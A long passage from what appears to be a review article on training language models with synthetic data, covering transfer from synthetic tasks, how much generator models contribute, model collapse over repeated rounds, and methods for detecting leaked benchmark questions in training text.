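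The same training data can affect models differently. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained Qwen3 and Gemma-3 on identical maths problems. Both got better at maths, but their scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Kabra and colleagues' results come mostly from Qwen models, so they may not hold for every model family.

### A new skill, an old skill or a familiar format?

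When a student trained on fictional worlds does better on real questions, there are three main explanations, and each makes different predictions:

- If the student has learned a new skill, it should solve questions that the original model cannot solve even with many attempts.
- If training has only elicited a skill, meaning that the student now uses an ability it already had more reliably, the original model should catch up when it gets enough attempts. Training on unrelated text might also work.
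- If the student has only become familiar with the answer format, a reward for the format alone should produce the same gain. So should a few worked examples in the prompt.

Kabra and colleagues tested whether formatting explained the gains by rewarding models for putting their answer between the required markers, whether or not it was correct. This raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 0.02 to 0.43 on HotpotQA, so much of that model's gain from training on fictional worlds probably came from learning the format. The other models already used the markers. The table shows HotpotQA F1 scores for two of those other models, with a standard error of about 0.02 for the first two rows.

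| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.36 | 0.59 |
| Reinforcement learning, reward for format only | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Reinforcement learning on GSM-∞ | 0.48 | 0.67 |
| Fine-tuning on GSM-∞ solutions | 0.40 | 0.58 |

Format explains little of the smaller model's gain, but the format reward alone produced more than half of the larger model's gain, though that estimate is very uncertain. Kabra and colleagues conclude that all of the Qwen3 models' improvement must come from learning to combine facts, but these results don't support such a strong claim.

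The last row shows that a high score on the synthetic task predicts transfer poorly. Fine-tuning on written-out solutions raised Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy on new GSM-∞ problems from 2% to 77%, compared with 65% for reinforcement learning, but helped much less on HotpotQA. *Reasoning Core* (2026) likewise found that tasks a small model had mastered transferred no better than tasks it had partly learned.

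Adding worked examples to the prompt is an easier way to check whether answer format affects scores. In *OraclePhys* (2026), a study of fine-tuning on structural mechanics, some fine-tuned models scored below the untrained model because they had not been trained on the kind of answer the test required. Putting two worked examples in every prompt removed these deficits, but the best fine-tuned model kept its lead, so format did not explain the main gain.

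If a model learns only a format, training should help it about equally at any stage of pretraining. *How2Everything* (2026), which trained models to write how-to instructions, also tested this prediction. Reinforcement learning raised the score by 3.56 points for a model 10% of the way through pretraining and by 20.33 points for the finished model. This counts against the format explanation and fits elicitation well, because the finished model had more abilities to bring out.

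Alemohammad and colleagues provide more direct evidence for elicitation. They took text that a Qwen model had generated without a prompt and grouped it by similarity to GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. Training on samples with no measurable similarity improved GSM8K scores as much as training on the more similar ones. The dissimilar samples are unlikely to have taught the model how to solve the problems.

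In other cases, the content of the training text matters. *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) used reinforcement learning on synthetic logic problems and measured the average score on real reasoning benchmarks, which was 49.39% before training. Problems with only if-then rules raised the score by 0.49 points, while problems of the same depth in a richer logic, with quantifiers such as "all" and "some", raised it by 8.10. With the number of training steps matched instead, the gains were 2.32 and 6.33 points respectively. Rewards that did not depend on correctness did not reproduce the improvement. These results are hard to explain by generic elicitation, although richer problems might draw out more of what a model can already do.

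Counting attempts is a more direct way to separate a new skill from an old one. If a model has probability $p$ of solving a question in one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ independent attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

A model with a $p$ = 1% chance of success per attempt has a 99.4% chance of succeeding at least once in 512 attempts. A model that fails all 512 therefore probably has much less than a 1% chance per attempt.

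In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) applied this test to questions that combine facts from memory with facts in the prompt. They used invented biographies and a student with 1.5 billion parameters, which could write out its reasoning. They prepared the student in two ways, and the table shows its accuracy after each, before reinforcement learning.

| Fine-tuning | Familiar chains of relations | Chains with a relation absent from training questions |
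|---|---|---|
| Questions from memory and questions from the prompt, separately | 35% | 24% |
| Combined questions | 90% | 18% |

Direct practice on combined questions worked very well for familiar chains but not for new relations. Reinforcement learning then greatly improved the student that had separate practice, including on new relations, and the same student before reinforcement learning did not match it even with 512 attempts. The student that had practised combined questions gained little, and its earlier version matched it within about 32 attempts. When Cheng and colleagues left out either kind of separate practice, the student no longer generalised well.

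They conclude that reinforcement learning can build a new combined skill if the model has already learned the parts, and that otherwise it only amplifies what the model can already do. This fits their data, but a fine-tuned model may repeat similar mistakes, so 512 failed attempts do not prove that the ability was absent. The new skill was also limited to questions about people and their relations.

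*When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on puzzles alone, first by fine-tuning and then by reinforcement learning. The model became able to solve a larger share of hard maths problems in repeated attempts, although neither stage included any mathematics. The study attributes this to general habits such as planning, checking and backtracking. A model that checks its work more often can solve more problems using mathematics it already knew, so the improvement could count as a new problem-solving skill or as better use of an existing mathematical one.

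## How much of the gain comes from the generator, and where does it stop?

EntiGraph's generator, GPT-4 Turbo, is a far stronger model than the student, so part of the student's improvement may come from what the generator learned outside the source corpus. A generator can add facts and also pass on ways of reasoning and explaining, which are harder to detect because no single sentence contains them.

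A student can even pick up knowledge that it was never directly trained on. *Dataset distillation for memorized data* (2025) trained models to memorise arbitrary data, then trained students to match those models' full probabilities over the possible answers for part of the data. The students also acquired information about the held-out part. Synthetic text passes on much less, because the student sees only the words the generator chose and not the probabilities of the alternatives. The experiment therefore shows that held-out information can leak, but it doesn't estimate how much leaks through text.

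One way to test how much the generator contributes is to swap it and keep everything else the same. Yang's weaker generator lowered EntiGraph's accuracy curve without changing its slope, and on QuALITY even a 70B generator did not lift any single method above RAG. But a weaker outside model still adds knowledge from outside the source, so a cleaner test uses a generator that has learned only from the source.

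### A generator trained only on the source

*Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* uses a large collection of web pages as its source corpus. The generator and the student have the same architecture and learn from the same pages.

1. The researchers look for pairs of related documents in the corpus, such as a scientific paper and the code that implements it. They keep pairs above a set level of similarity and drop those that share a run of 13 tokens, so that the second document is not a copy of the first.
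2. They take a model already pretrained on the corpus and train it to write the second document of a pair when given the first. This model is the generator.
3. They give the generator random documents from the corpus, and it writes a new, related document for each.
4. They pretrain a student from scratch on the corpus and the synthetic documents together.

Ordinary pretraining treats each document separately, so it gives a model little reason to learn how a film relates to its reviews. The researchers suggest that the generator has to infer the shared subject $c$ behind the first document $d_1$ and then write about that subject afresh:

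$$P(d_2 \mid d_1) = \int P(d_2 \mid c)\,P(c \mid d_1)\,dc.$$

The formula assumes that two paired documents share only $c$, which is rarely true of real documents. Still, the output looks consistent with the formula. Given an encyclopaedia page about the 1984 film *The Karate Kid*, the generator wrote a review of the 2010 remake. The review listed Will Smith in the cast, although he was one of the film's producers. Everything the generator had learned about the remake came from the corpus, so here its prior knowledge $K$ comes from the source $S$.

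The main comparison is between three students trained on the same number of tokens. The first trains on the source repeated about 20 times. The second repeats the source fewer times and fills the rest of its budget with synthetic documents, each used once. The third, called the oracle, trains on a much larger set of real text. In the smallest experiment, the source had 10 billion tokens and each student trained on 200 billion, including 75 billion synthetic tokens for the second student. In the larger ones, the source had 50 billion tokens and each student trained on a trillion. The table gives average accuracy on six sets of questions, in per cent.

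| Student | Source repeated | Gain with synthetic text | Gain with more real text | Share of the oracle's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters, 200 billion tokens | 47.66 | +2.32 | +5.54 | 42% |
| 3 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 55.35 | +0.84 | +1.73 | 48% |
| 6 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 58.29 | +1.32 | +2.26 | 58% |

In the smallest experiment, adding synthetic text raised the average almost as much as doubling the student's parameter count without it (2.69 points).

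The last row is only tentative evidence for the researchers' view that larger models benefit more, because nearly half of the 6B student's total gain comes from one benchmark, WebQuestions. Without it, the shares in the two larger experiments are 45% and 49%. WebQuestions is also noisy. In a side experiment, the researchers compared a model trained on 400 billion different tokens with one trained twice on 200 billion tokens. The two models' averages differed by less than 0.1 points, but their WebQuestions scores differed by more than 5 points.

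The gains in plain text prediction shrank with scale. In the smallest experiment, the synthetic documents lowered perplexity on held-out web text by 0.53, about half of the oracle's 1.02. The reduction was only 0.02 against the oracle's 0.12 in the larger 3B run, and 0.06 against 0.21 for the 6B model. The comparison also leaves out the computing needed to make the generator, which starts as a fully trained copy of the baseline model. The whole procedure therefore uses at least twice as much computing as the baseline.

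Still, this is some of the best evidence that synthetic text can get more out of a source without help from a stronger model. The only outside model that contributed to the training data was a small embedding model, used to identify related documents. This added some information, but far less than text written by GPT-4 Turbo. The students also improved even though automated checks found factual errors in 15.1% of the generator's documents in the smallest experiment and 6.5% with the 6B model, compared with 1.8% of real documents.

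To check whether the generator had learned relations between documents, the researchers trained another generator on random pairs. Its output had a similarity of 0.32 to the source document, compared with 0.66 for the normal generator and an average of 0.79 for real pairs. This confirms that training on real pairs teaches the generator to stay on the subject. The comparison covers only the texts, so it doesn't show how much of the student's gain depends on this.

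The source in these experiments covers millions of subjects, and the tests measure general knowledge. A firm with 300 pages of manuals could not pretrain a generator on them alone, because the model would not learn to write from so little text. The firm would have to start from a model that already knows a great deal.

### Text a model writes for itself

Such a firm could still avoid a stronger outside model by having the student write its own training text. This worked in an experiment that Kim and colleagues cited, where an 8B model rephrased the QuALITY articles to train on. But Alemohammad and colleagues found that a model can also improve by training on its own text without any source.

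In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B wrote about 5 million tokens without any prompt and was then trained on that text for 40 passes. Its scores on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag rose for 20 to 30 passes and then held steady. On GSM8K, the school maths benchmark, some gains did not last. With the most random of the three sampling settings, accuracy jumped early and then fell back towards its starting point. The score therefore depends on when training stops, and reporting only the best point would make the gain look more durable than it is.

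Training on the same amount of ordinary text from a public collection did not improve maths or code, so extra training alone does not explain those gains. But Llama 3.2 1B, trained in the same way on its own text, got no better at maths and substantially worse at code. It improved modestly on multiple-choice comprehension tests, though ordinary text often helped it as much or more on these.

The researchers then kept Qwen2.5-0.5B as the student and changed the generator:

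| Generator | Relation to the student | How much its text helped |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | The student itself | Most |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Larger model of the same series | Second |
| Qwen3-8B | Larger and more capable, from a later series with different training | Third |
| Llama 3.2 1B | Different family | Least, and often harmful |

Shared lineage between generator and student predicted the benefit better than the generator's ability did. In a reverse experiment, the Llama student gained no more from Qwen's text than from its own, which counts against the explanation that Qwen models write better training text than Llama models. At the most random setting, the Qwen student had almost the same average loss on its own text (9.10 per token) as on Llama's (9.01), yet only its own text improved its reasoning, so familiarity with the text does not explain the ranking either.

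Alemohammad and colleagues propose that text from a closely related model changes the student's parameters in directions that fit what it has already learned. They did not measure those directions, and they compared only four generators, mostly on one very small student. Their ranking also comes from text generated without source documents. When a generator works from documents, the content of those documents may matter far more than how closely the generator and student are related. EntiGraph raised Llama's score by almost 17 points using text from GPT-4 Turbo, which belongs to a different model family.

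In experiments on a source corpus, a stronger generator is not enough to attribute an improvement to distillation, because a more capable generator does not always contribute more. Using the student as its own generator does not isolate the source's contribution either, because training on its own text can bring out abilities unrelated to the source. Training the student instead on the same amount of its own text about other subjects would show how much of the gain comes from this effect.

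They also tested whether self-training merely rehearses memorised text, using Pythia models, whose pretraining data is public. They gave each model the first 50 tokens of 30,000 passages from that data and counted how many it continued word for word. Rehearsal should have raised this count, but for the 6.9-billion-parameter model it fell from about 540 to 34 after self-training, while the model's score on ARC-Challenge rose by about 2.5 points. Losing this recall could be a drawback for an organisation that needs a model to remember exact wording, such as the text of a contract.

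### More answers to the same questions

Even the best generator may eventually run out of useful things to write about a fixed source. In *When Does Generating More Help?*, Guo, Tong and colleagues (2026) measured this with exam questions instead of documents. They had a generator answer 1,833 mathematics questions and 2,010 physics questions repeatedly until it had 32 correct answers, with reasoning, for each question. They then fine-tuned student models on the first 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 answers per question and tested them on different questions from the same field.

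They describe a student's accuracy by

$$P(r) \approx P_\infty - A\,r^{-\alpha}.$$

Here $r$ is the number of answers per question, and $P_\infty$ is the ceiling, meaning the accuracy the student would approach with unlimited answers from this generator to these questions. $A$ is the student's distance from the ceiling with one answer per question, and $\alpha$ sets how fast that distance shrinks as $r$ grows. Suppose the ceiling is 50%, $A$ is 20 percentage points and $\alpha$ is 0.5. The student then scores 30% with one answer per question, 40% with four, 45% with sixteen and 47.5% with sixty-four, so each fourfold increase in answers halves the remaining distance.

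The formula comes from a model of what the answers contain. Suppose they display many separate skills, and one more round of answers displays skill $f$ with probability $q(f)$. After $r$ rounds, the student has still not seen it with probability $(1-q(f))^r$. Averaged over skills, weighted by how much each contributes to the score, this gives

$$P(r) = P_\infty - \mathbb{E}_f\left[(1-q(f))^r\right],$$

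where the average covers the skills that the generator can display at all. Common skills turn up in the first few rounds, and what remains is a long tail of rare ones. If the number of rare skills follows a power law, the remaining distance shrinks as $r^{-\alpha}$. If all skills were equally common, it would shrink exponentially, which is much faster.

EntiGraph's graph model has the same structure and the same kind of ceiling, with relations between entities in place of skills.

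The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, in per cent, after training on answers by DeepSeek-V3.1.

| Answers per question | Mathematics | Physics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.3 | 25.1 |
| 2 | 31.8 | 26.0 |
| 4 | 32.4 | 26.5 |
| 8 | 34.7 | 29.1 |
| 16 | 36.7 | 31.1 |
| 32 | 38.6 | 32.7 |

Each extra answer per question adds less than the one before. In mathematics, the last 16 answers added about as much as the 4 that took the total from 4 to 8. But every doubling from 4 answers onwards added between 1.6 and 2.6 points, with no sign of a limit.

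Guo and colleagues tested the formula by fitting it to the results for up to 16 answers and predicting the result for 32. The average error across two generators, two students and two subjects was 0.45 percentage points. Assuming that accuracy would not change after 16 answers gave an error of 0.85 points. Assuming that each doubling adds a fixed amount, with no ceiling, gave 0.54 points, which is nearly as good as the formula. The test is therefore strong evidence for diminishing returns, but only weak evidence for the value of $P_\infty$, or even for its existence.

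The best sign of a ceiling comes from the weaker generator, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The Llama student scored 34.1% in mathematics when trained on 16 of this generator's answers per question and 34.0% when trained on 32, and its physics score also stopped rising. The generator scored 46.6% in mathematics, so the student levelled off well below it.

Training the same students on answers from different generators directly measures how much a stronger generator contributes. At 32 answers per question, students scored between 4.0 and 8.6 points higher when trained on DeepSeek-V3.1's answers than on Qwen's. For the Qwen2-7B student in mathematics, switching to the stronger generator added 8.6 points, while going from 1 to 32 answers per question from the weaker generator added only 3.1.

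Besides giving better explanations, the stronger generator may let the student train on more of the hard questions, because the method drops questions for which a generator cannot produce enough correct answers.

### New questions against more answers

If a fixed set of questions covers a limited range of skills, new questions should eventually help more than further answers to old ones. Guo and colleagues tested this by comparing the full set of questions with a random half and a random quarter. They kept the total number of training examples equal, so the quarter had four answers per question for every one in the full set.

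In physics, the full set did best at every budget. In mathematics, the choice of set made no difference at the smallest budget, but the full set did better as the budget grew. The result also held for a different student model on a larger collection of mixed science and engineering questions. With a budget of 320,000 examples, one answer to each of 320,000 questions beat two answers to each of 160,000 and four to each of 80,000, and this advantage had grown with the budget.

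New questions have to come from outside to have this effect. DeepSeek-V3.1 was used to write about four times as many questions based on the original ones. Student models improved when the number of answers per question stayed the same, but this also gave them about four times as many training examples. With the total number of examples held equal, adding more answers to the original questions worked better than adding the new questions.

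Other ways of varying the text did not consistently help either. These included changing the randomness of the sampling, telling the generator to adopt different personas, selecting the most diverse answers, and having the generator correct its own mistakes. In mathematics, their average effects ranged from −0.99 to +0.35 points.

Keeping wrong answers in the physics data raised their share from 3.3% to 43.2%, but the student's best score rose by only 0.31 points. This is partly because the student also got questions that the filter would have removed. With the questions held the same, 15.4% of the answers were wrong and the score fell by about half a point, with a standard deviation nearly as large. The student learned almost as much from text with many wrong answers, so practice in writing out this kind of reasoning probably explains the gain better than learning the solutions does.

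All of these experiments test whether a student can solve new mathematics and physics problems, not whether it remembers a document. The method of generating the text seems to matter much more for remembering documents. For example, Lin and colleagues' student learned far more from Active Reading than from paraphrases of the same pages. Guo and colleagues' finding that the method hardly matters should therefore not be assumed to hold for documents such as company manuals.

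The advice to expand the source is also hard to apply when the source is fixed. A firm that wants a model to reason better can look for more questions, but a firm that wants a model to know the firm's manuals has to get as much as it can from those manuals, because documents from elsewhere won't supply the missing facts.

### Training on generated text over many rounds

So far the generator has stayed the same, and the student has trained on its text once. If each student becomes the generator for the next, errors can build up. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) calls this decline model collapse. Models first lose the rare parts of the original data, and later their output narrows until it barely resembles that data.

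Sampling alone is enough to cause this. Suppose one text in 10,000 mentions Lund and each model trains on 10,000 texts by the previous one. The chance that none of them mentions Lund is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{10{,}000}\right)^{10{,}000} \approx 37\%.$$

A model that exactly reproduces the frequencies in its training text will then never mention Lund again, and neither will its successors. Real models add errors because they cannot represent the data perfectly and training does not find the best possible fit.

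Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a language model with 125 million parameters on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, fine-tuned the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. When they kept none of the original text, the models still learned some of the task, but their predictions of real text got worse. Later models also produced sequences that the first model would never have produced. When each round included a random 10% of the original data, the decline was minor.

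Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, argue that the usual experiment is unrealistic, because people do not delete the old data each time a model writes more. They trained series of small language models on children's stories and either replaced the training data in every round or added the new text to everything that came before. With replacement, the loss on test stories rose from round to round. With accumulation, it stayed level or fell. (The "real" stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the result is about keeping the original data, whoever wrote it.)

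Accumulation also gives later models more text. A control experiment tested whether this explained the difference by growing the dataset at the same rate but filling it only with the latest model's output. Performance still declined, though more slowly, so the protection came from the older data.

For linear regression, they show why. If new data replaces the old, every round adds the same amount of error, and the total grows without limit. If the data accumulates, the fresh error in round $i$ is diluted and contributes in proportion to $1/i^2$. The total then stays bounded, because

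$$1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots=\frac{\pi^2}{6}\approx 1.64.$$

With a growing but purely synthetic dataset, the contributions shrink only as $1/i$, so their sum grows without bound. Even with accumulation, the error of a model that generates pictures of faces rose slowly, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Both sides now largely agree on the two extreme cases. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data, and lists accumulating real data and keeping its share high enough among the remedies. The two sides still disagree about how much harm a mixture does. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result by Dohmatob and colleagues in which collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. *Position* (2026), which warns about the effects on languages with little text,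 cites work suggesting that at sufficient scale about 1% synthetic data is enough to change how performance improves with more data.

Some of this disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Researchers have not agreed on a definition, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) notes. Some call it collapse when extra data helps a model less than it would have without the synthetic text, even though the model may still be improving.

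According to *Position* (2025), the expected number of rounds before total collapse in the simple sampling model is proportional to the size of the dataset multiplied by the entropy of the original distribution. For datasets of a realistic size, that number is so large that total collapse would pose virtually no present threat. However, rare facts can vanish much sooner, as the Lund example shows, and a small source corpus consists largely of rare facts.

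Someone who rewrites a source corpus can easily guard against model collapse by starting every round from the original documents, as EntiGraph does. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) supports this in theory. It analyses networks of models that train on one another's output and finds that a model can avoid collapse even if it trains only on synthetic data, provided that the data traces back only to stable sources. Collapse is harder to prevent for developers who collect text from the web. *SynthSentry* (2026) observes that the known remedies assume a trainer who controls the loop, knows the generator or has labels, and developers who scrape web pages usually have none of these advantages.

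## How can leaked test material be told apart from generalisation?

A generator trained on more than the source corpus may also have been trained on the test. If it writes a test question and its answer into the training text, the student model can memorise the pair, and the score alone won't show whether it memorised the answer or generalised. Searching the training text for test questions misses reworded ones, and a match is not always a sign of leakage.

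### How a test question gets into the training text

Suppose the test asks "Where was Mara's spouse born?" and the same question turns up in the synthetic text. There are three ways this could have happened:

- The question was already in the source. A manual may end with a quiz, and a web crawl may include pages that quote a benchmark. The generator then rewords the question along with everything else.
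- The generator saw the test during its own training and recalled it.
- The generator read the sentences about Mara and Odo and asked an obvious question about them. The tester had read the same sentences and asked the same thing.

Some models can recall much of a test. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) describes an experiment on four base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples from a benchmark and one more question, then let it keep writing after its answer. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question, any options or context, and the reference answer, none of which was in the prompt.

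Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, 85.4% of the science questions in OpenBookQA and 80.1% of the school maths problems in GSM8K. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9.1%, none and 0.8% of the same benchmarks, respectively. A prompt full of benchmark questions makes a model more likely to recite others, so a generator rewriting a manual would probably recite far fewer. Running this test on a generator before using it would still be a sensible precaution.

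Exact matching also understates what a model remembers. ERNIE reproduced only 6.1% of HumanEval+, which contains the same problems as HumanEval. This is probably because HumanEval+ has different reference solutions, and the researchers required an exact match with those too.

A model that has memorised an item might also have been able to solve it. When the researchers counted every leaked item as wrong, ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.17 to 68.55, and ERNIE dropped from first to last among the four models. Its HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66, which surely underestimates its programming ability. The adjusted score gives a lower limit on what the model can do without the leaked answers.

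### When the same question is legitimate study

A generator that has never seen the test can fairly write any question about the source, including one that the tester also wrote. Similarly, a person who reads a chapter and correctly guesses an exam question has studied well. A matching question doesn't matter if the claim is only that the student model now knows the source.

Overlap between the synthetic data and the test matters if the claim is that the student can reason, because the generator may have done the reasoning, even if no test material leaked. The overlap also invalidates the test if someone who knew the questions tailored the generator's prompts to them, a risk that Akyürek and colleagues acknowledged for their reversal test.

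A recalled question and an independently written one can look identical. This is a particular problem for public benchmarks such as SQuAD, because a generator given a SQuAD passage may already have seen it with its questions. One check is to write new questions about the same passages, using the same method as the benchmark, after the generator has finished. If the synthetic text answers 90% of the benchmark's questions but only 60% of the new ones, the generator has probably favoured the benchmark's questions. If the two figures are about equal, the overlap is what we would expect from covering the passages thoroughly.

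Incidental details can also reveal copying. One programming problem that ERNIE reproduced included the original's misspelling "examble". Two people may well ask the same question about a passage, but they are unlikely to make the same typing error or choose the same three wrong answers.

### Matching words, and how a paraphrase escapes

The standard way to find leaked test material is to search the training data for n-grams, or runs of $n$ consecutive words or tokens, that also appear in the test. GPT-3's developers treated a shared run of 13 as contamination, and GPT-4's used a run of 50 characters. The method is fast and simple, but a search for runs of 10 words misses a copy in which every tenth word has been changed.

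*Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang et al., 2023) gives an example from GSM8K. The original problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day", and the paraphrase begins "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day". Both versions ask for her daily income from the eggs left after breakfast and baking, and all the numbers are the same. The longest run of words shared by the two full problems is four, as in "muffins for her friends". A search for shared runs of 10 words therefore finds nothing, even though a student model that memorised the paraphrase could answer the original.

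To see how much this matters, they had a language model reword or translate entire test sets and trained models on the output. The table shows accuracy in per cent for models with 13 billion parameters.

| Test | Before | After training on the reworded test | After training on a translated test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 54.8 | 85.9 | 80.9 (Chinese) |
| HumanEval | 36.0 | 81.1 | 48.2 (the programming language C) |
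| GSM8K | 28.7 | 95.3 | Not tested |

GPT-4 scored 67.0 on HumanEval at the time, so a much weaker model had overtaken it by training on a reworded copy of the test. The experiment is an extreme case, because the models were trained on reworded versions of every test item, with 16 passes through them for MMLU. It shows how much reworded questions can raise a score, but not how much they have raised published scores.

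N-gram searches also produce false positives. Many algebra questions in MMLU present two statements and offer the same four options ("True, True", "False, False" and so on). Two such questions share a long run of text even when their statements are unrelated.

### Matching meaning

A second kind of search compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and close to 0 when they are unrelated. This can catch a paraphrase, but someone has to choose the threshold above which two texts count as a match. Yang, Chiang and colleagues found that no single threshold suited every subject. A threshold of 0.8 missed paraphrases in sociology, while 0.4 flagged many unrelated questions in abstract algebra, where all questions use similar language.

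Their own method uses an embedding search to find the training texts closest to each test question, then asks GPT-4 whether any of them is the same question in other words. They tested it on 200 pairs of questions, half of them paraphrases and half random, and measured the F1 score:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Precision $P$ is the share of flagged pairs that are copies, and recall $R$ is the share of copies that the method flags. A search for runs of 10 scored 0 on all paraphrases. One embedding model scored between 0.81 and 0.99 on English paraphrases, depending on the subject, but at most 0.18 on Chinese translations. The method that uses GPT-4 scored between 0.94 and 0.99 on both.

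Those scores would not hold in a real corpus, because copies are far rarer there than in a test where they make up half the pairs. Suppose a million documents contain 100 leaked questions, and a detector catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 0.1% of the other documents. It flags 95 real leaks and about 1,000 documents that contain no leaked questions, so its precision is under 9% and a person still has to check what it flags.

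Yang, Chiang and colleagues then searched real training sets and found reworded versions of 21 of HumanEval's 164 problems in CodeAlpaca, a synthetic dataset written by an OpenAI model. They call this contamination, but one of their examples is a request for a program that adds the numbers from 1 to $n$, a standard beginners' exercise that the model may have come up with independently. Their example from MMLU is similar. The test question is which meat is in a Reuben sandwich, and a training set contains a description of the sandwich followed by a question about its meat. A student could learn the answer from the description alone.

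### Four kinds of resemblance

Mehta (2026), in *Beyond Surface-Level Similarity*, compared six detectors on synthetic text that resembled MMLU, GSM8K or HumanEval in four different ways:

- Exact copies repeat benchmark questions word for word.
- Paraphrases keep the meaning of a question but change its words.
- Semantic matches are new questions on similar problems or topics, with no paraphrasing.
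- Reasoning matches are new texts that follow steps of reasoning similar to the benchmark's.

Three of the detectors are a 13-gram search, an embedding search and Yang, Chiang and colleagues' method. Min-K% uses the probabilities a model gives to the least likely tokens in a test question. If even these are high, the model has probably seen the question before. CDD checks whether a model's answers vary suspiciously little. Mehta's own hierarchical method applies Min-K%, then looks for clusters of similar embeddings, then compares reasoning steps. The table gives F1 scores.

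| Detector | Exact copies | Paraphrases | Semantic matches | Reasoning matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs of 13 | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.17 | 0.21 |
| Min-K% | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Embedding search | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.49 | Not reported |
| Embedding search and GPT-4 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.55 | Not reported |
| CDD | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| Hierarchical | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.65 |

Mehta's tables don't separate precision from recall, which makes the low scores hard to interpret. An F1 score of 0.165, the unrounded figure for runs of 13 on semantic matches, could mean that the search misses 91% of the matches and raises no false alarms, or that it finds them all and 91% of its alarms are false. These are different problems for someone cleaning a dataset. The headline improvement of 26.5 points on semantic matches is also too high. It is calculated against a best rival score of 0.49,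 but the method with GPT-4 scored 0.55, so the improvement is 20.5 points.

A more basic question is whether the last two categories are contamination at all. Synthetic problems that teach school mathematics will resemble those in a school mathematics test, and removing every similar problem would remove the material that teaches the subject. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* uses "benchleaking" only when test items themselves enter the training data, and calls practice on similar examples "benchmaxxing". Such practice can still inflate a score, but the remedy is to control for practice in the test's format rather than search more strictly for copies.

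Mehta's method also compares accuracy on the original questions with accuracy on paraphrases. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 82% to 64%, which suggests that the model had memorised some of the original wording. This check is less useful for synthetic data. A student model trained on 20 wordings of a leaked question may answer a 21st just as well, so the gap could disappear despite the leak.

Changing the correct answer is a stronger check than changing the wording. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task so that it contradicted a rule found only in its hidden tests, and the model Kimi K3.1 kept following the old rule. The same approach would work for a source corpus. If a tester changes Odo's birthplace to Malmö throughout the source before giving it to the generator, a student that still answers "Lund" must have learned that somewhere else.

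### What current synthetic corpora report

Niklaus and colleagues rewrote web pages as tables, FAQs, maths problems and tutorials, then searched 5 billion tokens of each corpus for documents that shared a 10-gram with any test item. The rewritten text averaged 735 such documents per billion tokens, compared with 841 in the original web text. The researchers conclude that rewriting does not increase contamination.

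That seems right for exact copies. But rewriting is meant to change the wording, so it would lower this count even if every leaked question survived. The count also varied with the generator, from 633 matches for Falcon 3 to 858 for Llama 3.2, which was more than the source had.

Other figures from the same audit are better evidence that leakage does not explain the results. If shared text were driving the scores, we would expect students trained on data with more flagged documents to score higher. REWIRE, an earlier synthetic dataset, had about 1,900 flagged documents per billion tokens, most of them matching HellaSwag or PIQA. Yet students trained on it scored lower on both tests than students trained on DCLM, the ordinary web text used as the baseline, which had 365 per billion. SmolLM2, the generator whose text produced the best students, had the second-lowest count of the six generators.

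Vitabile, Ranjan and colleagues (2026), in *QVAC Genesis III*, report much lower numbers. Their corpus contains 159.6 million synthetic documents on science and mathematics. A generator wrote multiple-choice questions from web pages, a small model tried to answer them, and the generator then wrote explanations. They flagged a document if it shared at least 60% of a test item's answer, along with other meaningful terms, or at least 40% of the item's passage. After checking, they confirmed 17 contaminated documents, compared with 313 in Cosmopedia-v2, an older corpus about a quarter of the size. They also checked 190 apparent matches with SQuAD by hand, and all were false alarms.

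The 17 documents contain GSM8K and MMLU questions that a model repeated word for word during generation, so they are a small but clear case of a model recalling a test. This count cannot be compared with that of Niklaus and colleagues, which required only a shared run of 10.

The corpus also resembled the test in ways that a search for copied text would miss. Its questions have four options, like MMLU's, and cover 19 of MMLU's subjects, such as college biology and high-school physics. A student trained on the more successful half of the corpus scored 30.26% on those subjects, against 20.39% for a student trained on Cosmopedia-v2. But the first student gave a clear answer 99.45% of the time, and the second only 72.71%. Counting only clear answers, their accuracy was about 30.4% and 28.0%. So most of the 10-point gain on MMLU seems to come from learning to give a clear answer, which doesn't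 require leakage.

Some teams search more aggressively. *Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (2025) looked for matching runs as short as 6 tokens, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer leaks. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) removed a patent from the training set if any patent from the same family was in the validation or test set. This prevents a different kind of leak, in which the training set contains a close relative of a test document but not the document itself.

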